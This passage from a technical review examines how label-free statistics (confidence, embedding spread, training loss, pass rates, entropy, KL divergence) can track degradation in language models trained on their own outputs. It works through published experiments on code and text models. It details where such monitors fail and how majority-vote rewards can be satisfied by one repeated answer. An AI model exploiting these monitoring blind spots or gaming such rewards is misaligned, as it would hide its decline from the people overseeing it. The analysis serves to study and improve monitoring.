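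The stable ranking is encouraging, but the monitor would still miss confident errors. Suppose the source error rate is 28% and 6% of source answers are flagged but right. The monitor later flags 30% of answers, so its lower bound on the error rate is 30% − 6% = 24%. This is below the source error rate, so there is no alarm. If 8% of the later answers are flagged but right and 23% are unflagged but wrong, the true error rate is 22% + 23% = 45%. The assumption holds and the bound is correct, but the monitor misses a rise of 17 percentage points.

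Sumit and colleagues also found that matching entropy to the starting model each round corrected overconfidence nearly as well as using labels. Matching entropy would not help this monitor much, because the threshold reset already deals with a general rise in confidence. Two other changes to training might suit the monitor better, since they improved the ranking, though they made the model underconfident. In their loop, most of the rise in confidence came from training on each generated answer twice, and the rest came from excluding unlikely tokens during generation. A loop that rewards confidence directly could damage the ranking more.

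How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the task and the measure. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions. When the models stated their confidence as a number, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with only 77% to 79% when confidence was measured by agreement among extra answers. On the judgement task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), however, stated confidence gave no useful information about correctness for five of six leading models.

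Agreement is a particularly poor proxy when a loop selects answers by majority vote. In Meyer and colleagues' test, the extra answers all agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A majority vote would keep these errors for training, and a monitor based on agreement would not flag them. The monitor should also use all the answers, including those the loop rejects. If the loop keeps only answers with at least 75% agreement, a monitor that flags answers below 75% will never flag anything in the training data.

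### Checking the assumption

Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their assumption requires labels from the test stream. The 1,000 source examples can't be used for this, because the assumption concerns errors on current data. To verify it for a model that trains on its own outputs, a team would need outside checks on some of each round's answers. If the team chose those answers at random, it could instead use the checks to correct the proxy's bias with Zhang and colleagues' method, and would no longer need the assumption.

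A label-free signal could still help decide when to pay for labels. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, uses changes in the inputs only to request labels and raises an alarm based only on the labels, because similar input shifts can accompany either lower or higher error. When a model trained to predict income in California was applied to Washington, DC, and South Dakota, the inputs shifted by similarly large amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

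The trigger can also shorten the delay before labelling when a model gets worse. A team that labels one case in 100 may otherwise wait 99 cases for its next label. Cao proves that a method that uses only past labels to decide when to label can't avoid a delay of about this size in the worst case, whereas a visible change in the inputs can prompt labelling sooner. But after harmless shifts, the trigger caused almost every case to be labelled. It would probably do the same in a self-training loop that generates its own prompts, because the inputs may change every round.

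## Drift measurements in language models trained on their own outputs

Researchers have to record a label-free statistic beside true accuracy in every round, starting with round 0, to find out whether it gives useful warning in a self-training loop. Published experiments rarely do this. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, recorded both for four code models, but their label-free figures begin only after the first round of training, when accuracy had already fallen sharply. Gu and colleagues followed their embedding statistic for 50 rounds but didn't measure accuracy.

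### The spread of embeddings over 50 rounds

Gu and colleagues tested their log-determinant monitor on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. They started with 1,000 passages of software documentation, each 64 tokens long. In every round, the current model generated one continuation of each passage, and they trained a model on those continuations alone. In one version of the loop, training restarted from the original model each round, so only the data carried over. In the other, training continued from the previous round's weights.

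They kept everything except the model fixed: the test prompts, the sampling settings and the embedding model, which turned each reply into 384 numbers. With v for a reply's embedding and n for the number of replies, the statistic is

ln det(Σ vvᵀ + 0.001 I) − 384 ln n

The determinant is the product of the embeddings' spread in each of 384 directions. The small added term keeps the logarithm finite when a direction has no spread, and the last term corrects for the number of replies. The table shows the change from the starting model.

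| Round | Restarted from the original model | Weights inherited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −51 | −51 |
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 8 | −159 | −483 |
| 11 | −172 | −656 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 42 | −152 | −2,192 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

A fall of 151, divided by 384, is 0.39 per direction, which means the typical spread (the geometric mean) shrank by about a third. A fall of 1,537 is 4.0 per direction, which means the spread shrank by about 98%.

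Nearly all of the contraction in the restarted run happened in the first eight rounds, although Gu and colleagues describe it as gradual. After that, the statistic moved up and down without a clear trend. The runs with restarts and with inherited weights looked the same for five rounds. An alarm set at −150 would have gone off in round 6 with inherited weights and in round 8 with restarts, so it could not have shown which run was about to get much worse and which was about to level off.

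The run with inherited weights also recovered twice, and nobody has explained why. Its embeddings were more spread out in round 35 than in round 8. A team that looked only at round 35, or compared it only with round 34, might have concluded that the model was improving. There was only one run of each kind, so we don't know whether such recoveries are typical.

### A jump that may come from missing replies

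A second statistic in the same paper casts some doubt on the steepest falls. It is meant as a cautious bound that allows for replies left out of the calculation:

Σ ln[1 + λᵢ / (b + 0.001)]

Here λᵢ is the spread in direction i, and b is the number of replies left out. In the restarted run, this statistic differs from the first by nearly the same amount in every round (8.2 to 8.9), so their agreement is not separate evidence of contraction.

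With inherited weights, the second statistic stayed within three points of zero for 18 rounds and then jumped to +1,921. The number of replies left out must have dropped to zero, most likely because the model was producing fewer usable replies. The squared length of each embedding is at most 1, so the λᵢ can't add up to more than n. If even one reply had been left out, the sum could reach 1,921 only with about 57,000 replies, and the test set has at most 200 prompts. Because of this limit, the formula doesn't support Gu and colleagues' suggestion that the model had started to rely on a few templates, which stretched the embeddings in a few directions.

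A shortage of replies would also lower the first statistic, since fewer than 384 embeddings can't span 384 dimensions. Part of the fall after round 19 may therefore reflect the number of replies rather than their similarity. The published tables don't give the counts. A model that stops replying has certainly got worse, but a team could see that by counting replies. The earlier fall, between rounds 6 and 11, came without any such jump, so it is better evidence that the replies were becoming more similar.

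### Early compared with what?

Gu and colleagues say that their statistic gives early warning. They base this on a comparison with two measures of repetition: the share of two-word sequences that were unique, and the probability that two phrases picked at random from the replies are identical.

| | Start | Round 50, restarted | Round 50, weights inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique two-word sequences | 72–73% | 33% | 25% |
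| Chance that two phrases match | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 75 | 1 in 10 |

The log-determinant fell ten times as far with inherited weights as with restarts, while the share of unique two-word sequences ended up only slightly lower. Across rounds, the correlation between the two statistics was 0.93 in the restarted run and −0.17 with inherited weights. A team's view of how serious the problem was would therefore depend on which statistic it picked.

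With inherited weights, the log-determinant fell sharply before phrases began to repeat heavily. But the experiment doesn't include task accuracy, and Gu and colleagues deliberately left out perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text), so the results can't show whether this drop came before the model got worse at anything.

The measured drift also depends on the choice of test prompts. In the restarted run, the statistic had fallen by 232 on creative prompts by round 50, but by only 51 to 81 on the other four kinds. These figures are noisy because each kind had few prompts, but a test set of mostly factual questions might have shown much less drift.

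### Code models and their true scores

Song and colleagues trained four open-weight code models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, on programs each model had written itself. In each of five rounds, the model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. SantaCoder trained only on code, while 20% to 30% of the training mix for StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder was natural language about code.

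Programming tasks suit this kind of study because answers can be checked with hidden tests. The table shows scores on MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems, when the loop had no filter. It also shows the training loss, which is lower when the model predicts its training text better.

| Model | Score at start | Score, round 1 | Score, round 5 | Loss, round 1 | Loss, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
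| SantaCoder | 29.4% | 17.2% | 1.9% | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 49.2% | 29.6% | 17.2% | 0.201 | 0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 58.2% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 0.109 | 0.040 |
| Code Llama-7B | 38.8% | 26.2% | 21.4% | 0.038 | 0.028 |

Between 44% and 73% of each model's total loss in score came in the first round. A statistic first recorded after round 1 is too late to count as a warning, so this study can't show that any such statistic moved before accuracy did.

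The scores are also noisier than the paper implies. Song and colleagues say they sampled 200 programs per problem, but every MBPP+ score they report from round 1 to round 5 is a whole number of problems divided by 378, the size of the test set. Sampling one program per problem would give scores like these. With one attempt at each of the 378 problems, the measured score has a margin of error of about three percentage points if the true score is 10%. The falls in the table are far larger than that, but many of the differences between filters are not.

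The study has no comparison model trained for the same number of steps on human-written code, so some of the first-round loss may come from fine-tuning on a small dataset, regardless of who wrote it.

### Statistics that moved with accuracy

Training loss and accuracy both fell in all four unfiltered loops. For StarCoder2, training loss and the MBPP+ score fell every round. The loss probably fell because the model's programs were becoming more predictable to the model itself, so the fall was not the good sign that developers normally take it to be.

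The pattern disappeared in some filtered loops. When StarCoder2 trained only on programs that compiled, its score fell from 28.8% in round 1 to 7.4% in round 5, while the loss moved between 0.026 and 0.048 with no steady trend. The loss also sometimes dropped for a single round without a matching change in accuracy. In one StarCoder2 loop, it fell from 0.040 to 0.014 in the same round that the score rose from 22.5% to 26.7%.

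A simple execution check did better in the unfiltered loop. Song and colleagues ran 500 generated programs and counted those that worked or failed only because a software library was missing. Their share fell from 55% in round 1 to 35% in round 5. Song and colleagues don't name the model, so these figures can't be compared with one model's scores, but all four models got worse over the same rounds. A team could run this check without knowing what each program should output.

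### Statistics that stayed still

The execution check stopped detecting drift once the training loop selected for programs that passed it. With a filter that kept only programs that compiled, the share passing the check was 88% in round 1 and 89% in round 10. Over the first five rounds with this filter, MBPP+ scores fell from 10.3% to 3.4% for SantaCoder and from 20.1% to 9.0% for Code Llama. Qwen2.5-Coder's score rose from 4.5% to 12.7% but remained well below its starting score of 58.2%.

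In another comparison, the training loops whose programs passed an execution check more often produced worse models. After five rounds without a filter, 35% of the selected programs passed, and the model kept 36% of its starting benchmark score. With execution filtering, 89% passed and the model kept 25%. With 5% fresh, verified code added to the filtered programs, 90% passed and the model kept only 18%.

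Two of the filters used the model's own judgement. One asked the model to compare "good" and "bad" as verdicts on each program and kept the quarter with the best scores, so its pass rate was fixed at 25% in every round. Song and colleagues report that the verdicts became more favourable as correctness fell. This result would be valuable for monitoring, but they don't publish the verdict scores for each round.

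The other filter kept the programs that were most predictable to the model. Its pass rate did rise, which Song and colleagues interpret as a sign that the filter was becoming less able to distinguish between programs.

| Model | Pass rate, round 1 | Pass rate, round 5 | MBPP+, round 1 | MBPP+, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 16.7% | 23.5% | 14.3% | 3.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 24.4% | 24.2% | 22.5% | 11.4% |
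| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 17.6% | 23.6% | 4.5% | 10.1% |
| Code Llama-7B | 22.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

The pass rate rose by almost the same amount for SantaCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, but one model's score fell and the other's rose. StarCoder2's score halved while its pass rate hardly changed. It is also unclear what the pass rate measures, because a filter that keeps the most predictable quarter should always pass 25%.

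### Why a pass rate says little about a filter

Song and colleagues' theory helps explain why pass rates are so uninformative. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and r(x, y) the probability that the filter accepts it. The accepted replies then have the distribution

p(y|x) r(x, y) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the filter's overall pass rate for that prompt. If the filter gives every reply the model writes the same chance of acceptance, r equals Z and they cancel. Training on the accepted replies is then the same as training on unfiltered ones. This is true whether the filter accepts 5% of replies or 95%.

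Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct. A filter that accepts 80% of the correct programs and 20% of the wrong ones passes 44% of all programs, and 73% of those it passes are correct. If the filter later accepts 44% of both kinds, it no longer separates correct programs from wrong ones, and only 40% of those it passes are correct. The pass rate is still 44%, so the team would need to know which programs in a sample were correct to notice the change.

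In round 5 of the Qwen2.5-Coder loops, 32% of the programs the model accepted in self-review passed the execution check, compared with 33% in the loop without a filter. The two loops had produced different models by then, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that self-review was selecting programs that run.

The unfiltered loops are similar to the control proposed earlier, in which a team trains a second copy of the model on randomly chosen replies. They suggest that filtering was not the main cause of the decline, because the models lost most of their ability even without it. For StarCoder2 and Code Llama, the unfiltered loop had a higher MBPP+ score in round 5 than any of the four filtered loops. Filtering may have done more to narrow the training data than to improve it.

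The paper's own stress test is a reason to be cautious about results from any single loop. Song and colleagues reversed some of a filter's decisions at random. The model kept 23% of its score on HumanEval (another set of Python problems) with no reversals, 4% with 5% of decisions reversed, and 26% with 20% reversed. More errors in the filter are unlikely to have helped, so results probably vary a great deal from one run to the next.

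### Flagging synthetic text in a mixed corpus

Most real training sets contain text from many sources, and a team may not know how much of it a model wrote. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, tried to measure this from the text alone, using three statistics:

- lexical diversity, based on the share of words in a passage that are distinct
- how quickly the frequency of word sequences drops from common ones to rare ones
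- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a passage is

They combine these into a distance from clean reference text:

s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f contains the three statistics for the corpus, and μ and Σ are their averages and covariances in the reference text. If the statistics are uncorrelated and lie 2, 2 and 1 standard deviations from their averages, the distance is 3.

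In 36 test corpora with known amounts of synthetic text, the combined distance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the synthetic share, compared with 0.97 for lexical diversity alone. But the synthetic text consisted of repetitive templates that the researchers had written by hand, which makes it easy to detect with a measure of vocabulary. In a separate test on text from four small models, the combined score ranked a generated document above a clean one 81% to 97% of the time, with only 12 documents of each kind.

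The most useful result for a self-training loop is that setting the alarm threshold on the reference documents can cause too many false alarms. When Myakala and colleagues took the threshold from the same 15 documents that defined the reference, the false alarm rate was 21% for legal, clinical and encyclopedic text, against a target of 5%. With a threshold from 100 separate documents, it was between 4.4% and 6.7% for all six types of text. Most of this text came from templates too, but the cause is general, because documents used to define a reference lie closer to it than new ones do. A team that monitors a loop should therefore set its threshold on round-0 replies that it did not use to define the reference.

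Finding synthetic text in a corpus also doesn't show that the text will harm a model. Myakala and colleagues mixed eight invented facts into a small corpus that was 70% synthetic, and trained a model on it. With nothing removed, the model recalled all eight facts when the synthetic text came from templates and seven when another model had written it. Removing the most suspicious 75% of the corpus reduced this to six and five, because it deleted some of the facts. The researchers attribute the lack of harm to their design, in which the model saw the facts often enough to memorise them. The test is therefore weak evidence about harm in real training, but it shows that discarding flagged text can reduce what a model learns.

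The experiments didn't include a training loop. All the synthetic text came from templates or a single pass of generation, so nobody knows whether the score would keep rising from round to round. In a closed loop, the team already knows that the text is synthetic, so the method would be more useful to a team that adds web text to its training data each round and wants to know whether that text is changing.

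### Falling entropy

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, name several signs that a model is degrading from training on its own outputs: the entropy of its outputs and the number of distinct word sequences fall, and the most common tokens become more probable. As they note, these signals are straightforward to monitor, but a fall in entropy is ambiguous.

Xie and Hu cite an earlier theoretical result that if a model trains only on its own samples, its distribution eventually shrinks to a single outcome. The probability of ending at a given outcome equals that outcome's initial probability.

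Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 30%, so the entropy of its answers is 0.61 nats. Each round, developers sample the model's answers and train the next model to give each answer as often as it occurred in the sample. Chance differences between samples shift the proportions of the two answers until one disappears permanently. In 70% of such loops the model ends up always right and in 30% always wrong, with entropy falling to zero in both cases.

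In this simple loop, the chance that two answers differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round, on average, where n is the number of answers collected per round, so it falls faster when fewer answers are collected. With 20 answers a round, it falls from 42% to about 15% in 20 rounds. In a real model, training on one prompt also affects answers to others, so the formula won't hold exactly, but the loop shows that entropy can fall a long way without any selection.

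Sampling settings can speed up the loss of rare outputs. Xie and Hu note that a low temperature, or a rule that ignores unlikely tokens, removes these outputs from the next training set. If the team changes such a setting between rounds, the entropy of the outputs will change even if the model stays the same.

### Majority votes and the distribution of answers

Some training loops reward each reply that agrees with the majority vote among the model's attempts at a problem. A model can earn full reward by being right every time or by giving the same answer to every problem, much like the image classifier that collapsed into a single class.

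A test on the distribution of final answers would catch a model that starts to give one answer too often. Suppose the answers to 1,000 problems are the digits 0 to 9, each equally common at first, and the model begins to overuse "1". When the share of that answer reaches 20%, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.08. This is below the usual threshold of 0.10 but well above 0.017, the 5% critical value for 1,000 answers and a large reference sample. At 50%, PSI is 0.88. The test requires no labels, but it does require the same problems each round.

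The vote can also select wrong answers on individual problems. If the model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins a vote of 25 attempts about 85% of the time. Training then makes that wrong answer more common. Across many problems, these wrong answers can be spread evenly over the ten digits, so the overall distribution of answers stays flat and PSI stays at zero.

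Looking at each problem separately would show that the model's attempts had come to agree. But the team would see the same rise in agreement whether the vote was right or wrong. They could also count the problems whose most common answer had changed since round 0, but this wouldn't show whether the changes were improvements.

### KL divergence and forgetting

A model can improve on the tasks it trains on while getting worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. KL divergence from the starting model might predict forgetting, since a model that has barely changed can't have forgotten much. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Song and colleagues recorded this divergence, so their experiments can't show how well it predicts forgetting.

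Only KL measured on prompts from an old task bounds the drop in accuracy on that task. If the average KL on those prompts is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality means that the average chance of a correct reply has fallen by at most √(0.02/2), or 10 percentage points. KL on the training prompts may still rise and fall with forgetting, if the same weight changes cause both, but the team would have to confirm this with labelled examples of the old task.

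Long replies weaken the limit because KL adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token reply has a KL of 2, and the limit on the fall in accuracy is then 100 percentage points. Comparing only the final answers can tighten the limit because it ignores changes in wording. The KL between two distributions of final answers is never larger than the KL between the full replies, but estimating it well would take many samples per prompt.

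### Wrong answers in varied wording

The hardest errors to detect are confident, consistent and phrased in many ways. Suppose a model used to give the correct maximum daily dose of a medicine, 4 grams. After several rounds of training on its own outputs, it gives 8 grams, in a different sentence each time. The replies contain as many distinct words and phrases as before, and the entropy of the wording is unchanged. Their embeddings are just as spread out, because replacing one number hardly changes a sentence's embedding. The entropy of the answer is still zero, because the model now gives 8 grams as consistently as it used to give 4.

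Entropy would rise temporarily if the model gave both answers for a while. A team might notice this if it measured entropy every round, but not if it compared only the first and last rounds. Comparing the stated doses with those from round 0 would reveal the change, provided the fixed prompts included a question about this medicine.

Myakala and colleagues cite earlier work in which models in such loops kept writing grammatical, confident text long after their factual accuracy had begun to fall. Programs can fail in the same way. A function that omits the last item of a list compiles, runs and can use any variable names, so it would pass the compile filter and would probably look normal in every statistic Song and colleagues recorded except the test scores.
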